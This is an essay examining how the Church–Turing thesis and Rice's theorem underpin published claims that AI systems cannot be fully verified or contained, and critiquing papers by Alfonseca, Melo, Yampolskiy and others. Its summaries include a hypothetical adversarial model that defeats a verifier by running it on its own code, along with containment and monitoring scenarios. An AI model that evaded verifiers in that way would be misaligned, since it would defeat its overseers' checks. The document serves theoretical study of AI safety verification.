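# The Church–Turing thesis in arguments that AI systems cannot be fully verified

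## The argument and the step that needs the thesis

The Church–Turing thesis, in its usual form, holds that a Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a computer, can compute whatever an effective method can. An effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that a person could follow to a result with pencil and paper, without insight. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently arrived at versions of the thesis in the mid-1930s, while showing that no general method can solve a famous problem in logic.

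Several papers now apply the same mathematics to artificial intelligence, arguing that no procedure can decide, for every AI system, whether it is safe. The theorems they rely on are about Turing machines, which are imaginary devices, so it is fair to ask why the results should apply to every auditor, test suite or future machine that might examine an AI system. The usual answer is the Church–Turing thesis. The strength of that answer depends a lot on who or what examines the system.

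### Turing machines and effective methods

A Turing machine works on an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding at most one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules gives a symbol to write, a move of one square left or right, and the next state. Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. The first moves the machine right when it scans a stroke, and the second makes it write a stroke and stop when it scans a blank.

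When a machine stops, its output is whatever is on the tape. On some inputs a machine may run forever and produce no output. Mathematicians therefore say that a machine computes a partial function, meaning a function that may lack a value for some inputs.

The table of rules is a finite string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape and give it to another machine as data, much as a compiler takes in a program's source code. Turing used this to describe a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine and an input, and simulates step by step what that machine would do. A modern stored-program computer works the same way, which is why computer scientists use "program" and "Turing machine" almost interchangeably.

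Effective methods are the older and looser notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for a method to be effective. It consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces the desired result in finitely many steps if carried out without error; a human being can, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. A standard example is the truth-table test in elementary logic, which anyone with enough patience can use to find out whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case. An effective method need not be practical, since with more than a few variables the truth table soon becomes too long to write out.

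### What no Turing machine can decide

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Textbooks usually credit the problem to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. A short proof shows that no Turing machine solves it.

Suppose there is a machine H that, given the text of any program P and an input x, always stops and outputs "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if it does not. We could then build a machine D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. D also has a text, so we can run D on it. If D halts, then H output "yes", so D loops. If D loops, then H output "no", so D halts. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

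A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable when, as here, no single Turing machine answers it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's results. To state it exactly takes two definitions. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the partial function a program computes, so that two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. **Rice's theorem: every non-trivial extensional property is undecidable over the class of all programs.**

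One concrete property is whether a program *ever outputs* some forbidden string, such as a code that opens a valve at a chemical plant. A program has this property if, on at least one input, it stops with that string as its output. The property is extensional, since it concerns only which outputs go with which inputs, and it is clearly non-trivial.

Suppose that a checker C can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs the forbidden string. Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program N that ignores its own input, runs P on x, discards the result, then outputs the forbidden string and stops. Writing N takes only the clerical work of pasting P and x into a template, and nobody has to run N. If P halts on x, N outputs the forbidden string on every input. If P does not halt on x, N never reaches its last instruction and outputs nothing. C's answer for N therefore determines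 whether P halts on x, so C would solve the halting problem, which has no solution.

A small change makes the proof general. Let the property be any non-trivial extensional one, and assume that programs that never halt on any input lack it. (If they have it, the proof uses the opposite property instead, since swapping the answers of a decider for one gives a decider for the other.) Let Q be a program that has the property. On input y, N now runs P on x, then runs Q on y and outputs the result. If P halts on x, N computes what Q computes and so has the property. Otherwise N never halts on any input and so lacks it. The proof of a 2021 theorem about deciding whether a program would harm humans uses the same trick, with harmful behaviour in place of the forbidden string.

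### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, or of how the program reaches its result. For example, anyone can check whether a program stops within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps.

Only a question about infinitely many cases can be undecidable, so no question about a single program is. For one fixed program, the question "does it ever output the forbidden string?" has one fixed answer, so either a machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. We may not know which, but decidability requires only that a correct machine exist. Murawski (2004), in *Church's thesis and its epistemological status*, gives the example of a function that equals 1 for every input if the Riemann hypothesis,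 an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is true, and 0 for every input if it is false. The function is constant either way, and every constant function is computable, so this one is computable even though no one yet knows which constant it is.

The argument also does not rule out a checker that confirms every unsafe program, meaning one that produces the forbidden string on some input, but may never give an answer for a safe one. A Turing machine can do this by running the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three, and so on. If any input leads to the string, this search eventually finds it. If no input does, the search goes on forever. No Turing machine can also confirm every safe program, because running the two searches side by side until one finished would decide whether any given program is safe.

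A sound verifier, one that never certifies an unsafe system but may fail to certify some safe ones, is still possible. A crude example would approve a program only if every line that produces output prints one of a fixed list of harmless messages. More refined verifiers approve more programs. But any sound verifier that is a Turing machine must miss infinitely many safe programs, since if it missed only finitely many, someone could make it complete by adding those to its approvals by hand. The theorem therefore rules out *full verification*, a procedure that stops on every system in the class, passes every safe one and fails every unsafe one. Most safety engineering has a much less demanding goal.

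### Why the thesis is not one of these theorems

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem are about Turing machines, and every term in them has an exact definition. The Church–Turing thesis is a different sort of claim because it connects Turing machines to the informal idea of an effective method. Church and Turing wanted that connection so they could conclude that no effective method solves the Entscheidungsproblem, the problem of deciding whether a given formula of first-order logic is provable.

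In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is provable. One can show that a method exists by exhibiting it, but as Murawski points out, showing that none exists requires a precise account of what counts as a method, because otherwise there might be one that nobody has thought of yet. Church and Turing each proved that no procedure of a precisely defined kind solves Hilbert's problem, and each then relied on the claim that every effective method is covered by that definition. This claim is the thesis, which Stephen Kleene later named. The argument about AI verification has the same structure, with "is this system safe?" in place of "is this formula provable?".

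Church's definition used recursive functions and functions definable in his lambda calculus instead of machines. He, Kleene and Turing proved that all three notions pick out the same functions of whole numbers. These results are theorems because every notion in them is formal. The thesis also involves an informal notion of a method, and the condition that a method demand "no insight" has no formal definition to reason from.

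Whatever a Turing machine computes, an effective method can also compute, because the machine's table is a list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote. That much is uncontroversial. The impossibility arguments need the converse, that no effective method can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The converse may be provable, since some logicians think that a perfectly good proof can use an informal notion such as "effective method", and others say that such a proof already exists. But the proof would need premises about what people do when they calculate, and neither the halting theorem nor Rice's theorem contains any.

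### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument that AI systems cannot be fully verified goes like this.

1. No Turing machine decides safety for all programs.
2. No verifier can do what no Turing machine can.
3. The AI systems in question are as varied as all programs.
4. So a given AI system cannot be verified.

Step 1 is a mathematical claim once safety has been defined as an exact property. The proof above covers the property "never outputs the forbidden string". Whether such a property captures what people mean by a safe system is a matter of judgement.

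Step 2 is where the thesis, or some relative of it, has to go.

Step 3 is a claim about AI systems, and its truth depends on what people build. The proof of Rice's theorem works by giving the checker purpose-built programs like N, which contain an arbitrary computation. If the class of systems under inspection contains no such programs, the proof does not apply to it. Suppose every system in the class accepts one of a finite list of inputs and always stops within a million steps. Then a checker can fully verify each system by running it on every input and looking at the results, though this would be tedious and might take too long to be practical.

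Step 4 goes further than the other three steps justify. Even if all three are true, they show only that no verifier is right about *every* system in the class. They don't show that any particular system cannot be verified, at least if "cannot be verified" means undecidable, because one of the two trivial machines that print "yes" and "no" gives the right answer for that system. Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion must mean something else by the phrase, for example that no one could ever prove the system safe, and argue for that separately.

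### Three kinds of verifier

Step 2 is really several claims under one wording, and they differ in how much they ask us to accept.

If the verifier is software on an ordinary digital computer, it can do no more than a Turing machine can, so step 1 already covers it. This case does not need the thesis, because one can prove, language by language, that a Turing machine can carry out whatever a program in that language can. I would not call this a minor case, since most proposed checkers are programs. But the papers' conclusion is usually about every possible verifier, and the argument needs the thesis to reach it.

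A safety auditor might instead follow a manual that prescribes every step and leaves nothing to judgement. Nobody has turned the manual into software, and it may use ideas that no programmer has thought of. To conclude that it also cannot achieve full verification, one needs the Church–Turing thesis in its original sense, which is about effective methods like this one. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, state this version in terms of a human who works systematically with only paper and pencil, and whose supplies and time are unlimited but finite.

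Turing analysed what human calculators do, and a machine need not work the way a calculating person does. The logician Robin Gandy seems to have been the first to separate the claim about human calculators explicitly from the claim about machines, in 1980. He noted that the claim about machines fails for some imaginary devices that obey Newton's mechanics, where signals may travel at any speed. Jack Copeland has stressed that the lack of an effective method for logic's main decision problem is consistent with some machine being able to solve it, in a way that no clerk could imitate. An argument about verifiers that may be any physical device therefore needs the physical Church–Turing thesis, the separate claim that no physical device can compute what a Turing machine cannot. Whether this claim is true depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its main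 versions as open questions.

People easily confuse the Church–Turing thesis with its physical versions, which concern what physical systems can compute. In 1989, for example, the computer scientist Christopher Langton presented the halting problem as a formal limit on the behaviour of machines in general, although the proof covers only Turing machines. The agreement between Church's, Turing's and Kleene's definitions does not support a physical version, since all of them were attempts to capture what a person can calculate by rote. For verification, the most relevant physical version is probably the one in Boker and Dershowitz, which concerns what a human can compute systematically with the aid of any physical device. An auditor could use a natural process that settled the safety of every program only if they could put the question to it and read the answer.

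The remaining case is a mind using insight. An experienced researcher might see that a system is safe without following any procedure she could write down. The Church–Turing thesis does not cover her judgement, because the definition of an effective method excludes insight. Selmer Bringsjord has argued that people can effectively decide which stories are interesting although no Turing machine can, and that this refutes the thesis. In a review of the essay collection *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, Smith (2007) replies that effective decidability requires a step-by-step algorithm, not just some way of deciding, and that no one can tell by introspection that they are using one. This seems right as a defence of the thesis, but it also means that the thesis gives no reason to think the researcher's judgement stays within the limits of a Turing machine.

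Kurt Gödel objected in 1972 that Turing had ignored the constant development of the mind, whose distinguishable states might grow in number without limit. Kleene answered that an algorithm must be something one person can describe completely to another before anyone applies it. This answer defends the claim about algorithms by excluding the developing mind from its scope. Ruling out the insightful verifier requires a further premise, that human reasoning of *any* kind cannot outperform Turing machines, and the Church–Turing thesis does not provide it. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing thesis, and the Church–Turing fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the best-known arguments from the thesis to the view that the mind is a computing system and judged them unsound. Someone could instead combine the physical thesis with the claim that the brain is a physical device like any other, but both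 are claims about the world, and neither is the Church–Turing thesis.

Anyone who argues that no possible verifier could fully verify AI systems therefore has to defend more than the Church–Turing thesis. None of this shows that a clever person or an exotic machine could fully verify them.

### Four readings of the thesis

Even where the Church–Turing thesis is the right premise, philosophers disagree about what kind of claim it is, and so about what could count against it. Roman Murawski and Jan Woleński sorted the positions in "The Status of Church's Thesis", a chapter of *Church's Thesis After 70 Years* (2006), which Olszewski, Wolenski and Janusz edited. Smith, who reports their list, doubts that all four are real options. He thinks that the claims people have taken to be empirical are the ones about humans and physical machines, and he sees no clear difference between the founders' talk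 of definition and the idea of an explication. In order of rising plausibility, as Murawski and Woleński saw it, the thesis is:

- an empirical hypothesis, which evidence supports and a counterexample could overturn;
- an axiom or theorem, which one either accepts as a first principle or proves from others;
- a definition, which lays down what "effectively computable" is to mean;
- an explication, which replaces a vague notion with an exact one that fits the clear cases and is more useful.

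## Published proofs that no general checker for AI safety exists

Most published proofs about AI safety don't use the Church–Turing thesis in their formal part, so it makes no difference to that part whether the thesis is a definition, a theorem or a hypothesis. The thesis comes in, often unnamed, when researchers describe what they have proved. For example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can perfectly contain a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people.

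### The harm-checker and HaltHarm

The argument starts from the optimistic assumption that we can already keep a superintelligence in perfect isolation while human experts test it and decide whether to let it out. The question is whether the experts could be sure of deciding correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues make the question exact with two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE. The input D may be enormous, since it represents the state of the world as the machine receives it. They leave harm undefined and assume that someone could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. This assumption makes the checker's task easier, which strengthens the proof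 that it fails anyway.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a program that harms humans and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T halts on I. T cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Suppose some program computes Harm correctly for every R and D. With HaltHarm as R and the pair (T, I) as D, it would return TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T runs forever. This would work for any T and I, which would solve the halting problem, so no program computes Harm. This is their Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

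Unlike the proof of Rice's theorem, the argument uses the same program R every time and changes only the input D, so the infinitely many cases that undecidability requires all come from the inputs.

Alfonseca and colleagues remark that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the run of R on D in isolation, so that the check itself harms no one. They add in their abstract that containment requires simulating the superintelligence's program, which they say is impossible both in theory and in practice. Neither claim is right as it stands. A checker can often give the correct answer without running anything. If no instruction in a program affects the outside world, the program is harmless whatever it computes. If T's table sends it back and forth between two squares forever, anyone who reads the table can see that HaltHarm will never reach its second step. Simulation is also possible,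 since a universal machine can simulate any program step by step, but there is no general way to tell from an unfinished simulation whether it will ever end.

The proof assumes only that Harm gives the right answers, by whatever method. This matters because a proof that applied only to checkers that work by simulation would leave designers free to look for a different kind that might succeed.

### From HaltHarm to a superintelligence

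HaltHarm is not intelligent, so Theorem 1 alone establishes nothing specific to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence with Assumption 2. They argue that because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and D must include every input that a universal machine can run. R's language must also contain at least one operation that harms humans in a finite time. They take this to mean that a superintelligent machine includes all the Turing machines, and conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable.

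This step wrongly infers what a machine will do from what it can do. For example, a laptop might simulate any Turing machine its user types in. Its programming language has a harmful command, but the simulator never calls it. The laptop satisfies Assumption 2 and is harmless on every input. The proof works only if the class of superintelligent programs contains some that run T and then cause harm.

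This argument is fairly easy to repair. Suppose a superintelligent program S never harms anyone, and add a background task that runs T on I one step at a time and calls HarmHumans() if T halts. The modified program does everything S does, so it is still superintelligent, and it harms humans exactly when T halts on I. If the class contains S and all such modifications of S, no program can correctly decide which of its members are harmless. (If no superintelligent program were harmless, a checker could always return TRUE and be right.) But the repaired argument is about a class full of deliberately sabotaged systems, and Assumption 2 gives no reason to think the systems people want to check form such a class.

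Alfonseca and colleagues don't separately prove the step from harm to containment, but there is a short proof. Control allows a run exactly when it is harmless, so one could compute Harm by checking whether Control allows the run. If Harm is not computable, Control isn't either. A strategy that blocks every program is computable, but it does not count as Control because it also blocks harmless ones.

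Control also has to decide before the run begins. A monitor that acts during the run could contain HaltHarm perfectly without predicting anything, by letting T run for any length of time and cutting the power just before HarmHumans() starts. This works only because the harmful step in HaltHarm is labeled, which is rarely true of real harms. Still, the corollary concerns only prediction, which is one way of containing a machine.

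They conclude that, in practice, we must accept a small but positive error rate, even in the best case, when we decide whether a machine is harmful. That is true if refusing a safe machine counts as an error. A sound verifier makes only this kind of error, so it never approves a harmful machine.

### An assumption in the text and a definition in the box

Alfonseca and colleagues, unusually for this literature, name the Church–Turing thesis, but they treat it in two incompatible ways. They define a function as computable, in a terminology box, if a program can compute it, or "more formally" if a Turing machine can. That definition makes it trivially true that a Turing machine can compute every computable function. Yet in the main text they describe the same statement as the assumption of Church and Turing. It is an assumption only if "computable" has its older, informal meaning of computable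 by an effective method.

They then restate the thesis "in other words" as the claim that a problem is solvable *if* some Turing machine computes it. Nobody disputes that direction, but an impossibility result needs the converse, that a problem is solvable *only if* some Turing machine computes it. The error doesn't affect Theorem 1, but it reverses the premise that would extend their result beyond Turing machines.

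The Church–Turing thesis could enter the proof at one point, the opening supposition that the harming problem is decidable, "that is", that Harm is computable. According to the same box, a problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. If "algorithm" means a program, the step from decidable to computable follows by definition, and the theorem is ordinary mathematics. If it means any exact method, including one that a person carries out by hand, that step assumes the Church–Turing thesis.

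The reduction from halting to harm holds whether or not the Church–Turing thesis is true. Anyone who could determine for every program whether it causes harm, by whatever method, could use the answers to determine whether every program halts. The thesis matters only to the further question of whether anyone could solve the halting problem.

Whether the paper's argument needs the thesis depends on who does the checking. The paper concludes that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. That checker is a program, so Theorem 1 applies to it without the thesis. In the paper's opening scenario, however, human experts do the testing. If they follow a manual that leaves nothing to judgement, the thesis is needed to apply the theorem to them, but if they rely on insight, even the thesis is not enough.

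### When Rice's theorem covers safety

Rice's theorem already covers nearly every question about a program's results, so HaltHarm may seem unnecessary. Alfonseca and colleagues invoke the theorem later in the paper, stating that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable and giving "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. As worded, this is false because it omits the condition that the property be extensional. Whether safety meets that condition depends on how we define safety.

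Suppose a program reads a list of symptoms and prints a dose, and we call it safe if it never prints a dose above the legal limit. Any two programs that print the same doses for the same symptoms are equally safe, so this property is extensional and Rice's theorem applies directly. Now suppose a program moves a robot arm and prints "done" after each task. Two such programs can print the same output for every input, while only one of them swings the arm through the spot where a worker is standing. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of safety, because one program can be safe and another unsafe even though they compute the same function.

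Programs that are not supposed to stop raise a similar problem. A program that controls a power grid may act continuously for years without producing a final output. It then computes the same partial function as a program that loops forever and does nothing.

A reduction like HaltHarm handles these cases because it works with the harmful act itself. In their terminology box, Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine so that it acts on the world as a function of its program's output, which would make harm extensional after all. In their proof, however, the program performs HarmHumans() as it runs. The reduction is valid under either description.

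The argument requires that running T does not itself count as harm, and that the harmful act still counts however long T takes. The second condition fails if safety is defined as "causes no harm in its first million steps". A checker can decide this property for any given input by simulating a million steps, and HaltHarm is no obstacle because T may still be running when the checker stops. The first condition fails if safety means never using more than a gigabyte of memory, since T might use more than that. This property is also decidable for a given input. A program confined to a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible configurations, so if it doesn't stop, it must eventually repeat one and then loop forever.

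One can also adapt Rice's theorem to actions by defining a program's "output" as the complete, ordered record of what it does to the outside world, whether or not it ever stops. Programs with the same record then count as equivalent, and the usual proof still works as long as running T adds nothing to the record. This version is probably closer to what people mean when they cite the theorem in discussions of AI.

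### Alignment as a property of outputs

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem without any such adjustment. A version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Melo and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it implements the objectives that people intended for it. They assume that someone has already solved the problem of stating those objectives, which researchers call outer alignment, by writing a judge. The judge is a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns True or False. They pose the remaining problem, inner alignment, as whether the AI's outputs satisfy the judge for every input.

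The judge evaluates only inputs and outputs, so alignment in this sense is extensional. To make it non-trivial, so that some programs pass and others fail, Melo and colleagues require that the judge reject at least one output for some input and accept at least one output for every input. Rice's theorem then implies that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary" and recommend building systems that are certain to halt.

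They also give an informal argument that shows how a checker fails. Suppose a verifier V reads the code of any model and the code of the judge, and reports whether the model is aligned. Someone could then write an adversarial model that contains V's code, obtains a copy of its own code, and runs V on itself. The model gives an output that the judge rejects if V reports that it is aligned, and only outputs that the judge accepts if V reports that it is misaligned, so V is wrong in both cases. A model can obtain its own code using the same technique as programs that print their own text, which are a familiar programming exercise.

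The adversary can only contain V if V is a program. If V is a team of auditors following a manual that nobody has turned into software, there is no code to copy, and the adversary cannot be written. The Church–Turing thesis fills this gap because it implies that some program does what the manual prescribes, even if nobody has written it. Melo and colleagues do not need the thesis for their result as first stated, that no program decides alignment, but their closing remarks make the wider claim that a "general method" is impossible.

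Their formal proof has a small gap of another kind. It builds a new machine that first simulates a machine M on some input and, if M halts, computes a function that has the property in question. If M never halts, the new machine never outputs anything, so the proof assumes that a system that never answers lacks the property and is misaligned. Such a system could reasonably be considered aligned, since the judge never gets an output to reject. In that case the proof can use the opposite property, as the general proof of Rice's theorem does.

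### Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, had reached a similar-sounding conclusion with an argument that hardly involves Turing machines. By a verifier he means an agent that checks a proof step by step, which can be a person, the mathematical community, software or an imaginary oracle. Verifiers make mistakes, so we can trust a checked proof only as far as we trust its verifier. A second verifier can check the first, and a third can check the second, but we never reach one that needs no checking. In practice the chain usually ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify. More checking raises the probability that the proof is correct but never makes it certain.

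Yampolskiy treats checking software as a special case of checking proofs, so the regress applies to programs too. Because an AI system is a program and can also serve as a verifier, he concludes that AI is unverifiable and that completely accurate verification is impossible "even in theory".

The regress rules out absolute certainty about anything that anyone has ever checked, including long division, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. It is also a different limit from undecidability. The truth-table test of elementary logic is a correct method that always gives an answer, so the question it settles is decidable, but a tired person may still make a mistake when filling in the table. The halting problem would remain undecidable even if nobody ever made a mistake.

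For the same reason, the regress does not depend on the Church–Turing thesis. Yampolskiy's classification includes a hypothetical "Halting Verifier" to which the halting problem does not apply, but by his own reasoning someone would have to check that verifier as well. He mentions Rice's theorem only in a list of further obstacles to checking proofs, next to hardware failures and proofs of exponential length, and he derives nothing from it. He comes closest to the later theorems when he quotes David Jilk's remark that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a fixed set of rules.

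He also suggests that capability and control trade off against each other, much as position and momentum do in quantum mechanics, so that the more intelligent a system is, the harder it becomes to predict, control or verify. This trade-off would set AI apart. It may well exist, but he offers it as an analogy and does not prove it.

Yampolskiy repeated the claim of unverifiability in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he tried to show that controlling advanced AI is impossible in the strict sense, using mathematical proof where he could. He focused on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He granted that we can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and called such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

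That concession is hard to reconcile with the regress, because whoever verifies the tic-tac-toe program is as fallible as anyone else. If the program still counts as verified, the regress cannot prevent us from verifying a more capable system in the same sense. The argument has to rest on something specific to capable systems, and a theorem like that of Alfonseca and colleagues is at least a candidate. The 2016 paper is also less pessimistic than its main claim suggests. Yampolskiy expects that probabilistic methods could give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which is how most engineers already think about safety.

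### How the papers treat the thesis

Three papers from 2026 apply Rice's theorem again, and they differ mainly in how far they take the conclusion. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) asks whether any procedure "under any formalism" could certify alignment with the force of a mathematical guarantee. She considers variants of transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, that can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. She counts a system as aligned if it scores high enough on a measure that depends only on its inputs and outputs. Two simple systems, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0, show that this property is non-trivial. By Rice's theorem, no Turing machine gives the right verdict on every such system. To extend this result to "any formalism", she needs the Church–Turing thesis, which she doesn't mention.

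Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defines an alignment property as a set of partial computable functions. He acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not cover properties such as the number of states in a machine's description, but argues that it covers alignment because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. The robot arm example shows, however, that what a system does can differ from which function it computes. Gumbau Mezquita takes the word "unverifiability" from Yampolskiy and recasts the regress, originally about fallible checkers, as an undecidability theorem about towers of self-modifying supervisors. He calls the undecidability of verification a fact about "every possible verifier" but, like Agarwal, never names the Church–Turing thesis, which this claim would require.

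Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more modest claim. He concludes only that no computable certifier can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it counts as an artificial general intelligence relative to a set of tasks and a budget of time and computing power. He says explicitly that "computable" has its technical meaning, and a claim of this form does not depend on the Church–Turing thesis. However, the agents must all stay within their budgets, while Rice's theorem relies on programs that run an arbitrary computation for as long as it takes. Majumdar does not show that his class of agents contains any such programs, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies.

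*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the fullest statement of the thesis in this literature. It postulates that a function is effectively calculable if and only if a deterministic Turing machine computes it, and it treats this postulate as open to the "Bayesian methods of science", so evidence can make it more or less credible. It states the physical Church–Turing thesis separately, replacing "effectively calculable" with "physically calculable". One direction of the physical version is easy to support, because a person working by rote with pen and paper is a physical system and can carry out any Turing machine's instructions. The other direction, that a Turing machine can compute every physically calculable function, would limit a verifier made of exotic hardware. The paper supports it by noting that classical computers can simulate quantum computers, though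 the simulation may take exponentially longer. This is an important example, but it cannot establish the claim for every physical device.

In the table, "unneeded" means that the authors' conclusion follows, if it follows at all, without the thesis.

| Paper | Property | Class of systems | Theorem or argument | Church–Turing thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2016 | Correctness, with complete certainty | Proofs, software and AI systems | Regress of verifiers | Unneeded |
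| Alfonseca and colleagues | Running a program on an input harms humans | All programs, then superintelligent ones | Reduction from the halting problem; Rice's theorem as a second route | An explicit assumption in the text; unneeded if the checker is a program |
| Melo and colleagues | A judge accepts the output for every input | Arbitrary AI models, taken as programs | Rice's theorem; reduction from the halting problem | Unneeded for "no program"; a silent assumption behind "no general method" |
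| Agarwal | A high enough alignment score over all inputs | Transformers that can simulate any Turing machine | Rice's theorem | A silent assumption behind "under any formalism" |
| Gumbau Mezquita | The computed function belongs to a set of safe functions | AI systems that can simulate any Turing machine | Rice's theorem | A silent assumption behind "every possible verifier" |
| Majumdar | Being an AGI, relative to given tasks and resources | Agents with finite descriptions and limited resources | Rice's theorem, though its application is doubtful | Unneeded |

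## The view that the thesis is a definition

Alfonseca and colleagues follow a precedent as old as the thesis in defining "computable" as "computable by a Turing machine". In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) gave his purpose as "to propose a definition of effective calculability". If the thesis is a definition, asking for proof or evidence of it seems a mistake, like asking for evidence that a triangle has three sides.

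### Church's two definitions

Church called a function effectively calculable if an effective method can produce its values. He offered two exact replacements for this notion, both for functions of positive integers.

The first uses his lambda calculus, a notation in which numbers themselves are rules for substituting symbols. The numeral 2 is the formula λab.a(a(b)), which means roughly "given a and b, apply a to b twice", and the numeral 3 applies a three times. To calculate, we replace a formula's variables with whatever the formula is applied to. For example, the formula λnab.a(n(a, b)) adds one to n by applying a once more than n does. Given 2, it becomes λab.a(2(a, b)). Writing out the 2 and substituting again gives λab.a(a(a(b))), which is 3. A function is λ-definable if some formula produces its value this way for every positive integer.

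The second replacement is the notion of a recursive function, which is defined by equations. For example, the equations d(1) = 2 and d(x + 1) = d(x) + 2 define doubling. Substituting 1 for x gives d(2) = d(1) + 2, and replacing d(1) with 2 gives d(2) = 4. A function is recursive if a finite set of equations yields exactly one value for each number by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. Anyone can find the function's value for a given number by deriving equations until one gives that value.

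Church took the agreement between two such different definitions as a further reason to believe that they had captured the ordinary notion.

### Why a negative answer needs a definition

Church was interested in problems that ask for an effectively calculable function with a certain property. One of his examples asks for a function f such that f(n) = 2 exactly when the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive integers. He pointed out that the problem is trivial without the words "effectively calculable". A function that equals 2 for those values of n and 1 for all others exists whether or not anyone can work out which values they are.

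Murawski's point that a negative answer to Hilbert's problem needs an exact account of what counts as a method applies here too. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Turing later compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people use without difficulty until someone asks about rhubarb or tomatoes. Such loose usage is good enough for everyday purposes, but not for a proof about every method that anyone might propose.

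Church's main proof shows where the definition does its work. Some lambda formulas eventually reach a "normal form", in which no substitutions remain to be made, while others never do, much as some programs never halt. Suppose that an effective method could tell which formulas have a normal form. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a list of all the formulas that have one, and define a function E as follows:

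- if Aₙ applied to n reduces to a number m, then E(n) = m + 1;
- if it does not reduce to a number, then E(n) = 1.

The supposed method makes E effectively calculable, because we can use it to find out when there is no point in waiting for a result. In his informal outline of the proof, Church writes that E is "therefore" λ-definable, by some formula e. Since e has a normal form, it must be on the list. But e applied to n never gives the same result as Aₙ applied to n, so e cannot be on the list, and the supposed method does not exist.

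The inference marked by "therefore" relies on the definition. The description of E is a recipe that a person could follow, but it does not guarantee that a lambda formula can do the same job. Church can move from the recipe to a formula because he has defined the effectively calculable functions as the λ-definable ones. In the full version of the proof, he assumes from the start that the method is recursive, so he needs the definition only at the end, to get from "no recursive function" to "no effective method".

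As a corollary, Church showed that the decision problem is unsolvable for any sufficiently strong system of logic that meets a certain consistency condition. He proved the same for first-order logic in a short note that year.

### Stipulation, report and explication

Whether a definition can be wrong depends on what it is for. A stipulation sets how someone will use a word. If a lease defines "the premises" as the ground floor, a tenant can dislike the clause but can't call it false. Murawski observes that if the thesis were a stipulation, accepting it would be a matter of taste or convenience. It would be vacuously true for those who accepted it, leaving nothing of substance for anyone who rejected it to argue about. He finds no one in the literature who treats it that way.

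A report of usage describes what people already mean by a word, and it is false if they mean something else. Rescorla, in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the recursive functions are exactly the intuitively computable ones, but denies that Turing's work tells us what "computable" means. Turing machines work on symbols, so someone has to say which symbols stand for which numbers, and some choices make uncomputable functions look computable. Suppose we numbered programs so that a program's numeral ended in 1 if the program halted and in 0 if it did not. A machine could then "solve" the halting problem by reading the last digit. We could rule this out by requiring that people can compute the correspondence between symbols and numbers, but then the analysis would use the notion it was supposed to explain. I find this convincing against the thesis as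 a report of meaning, but it doesn't count against the thesis as a claim about which functions people can compute.

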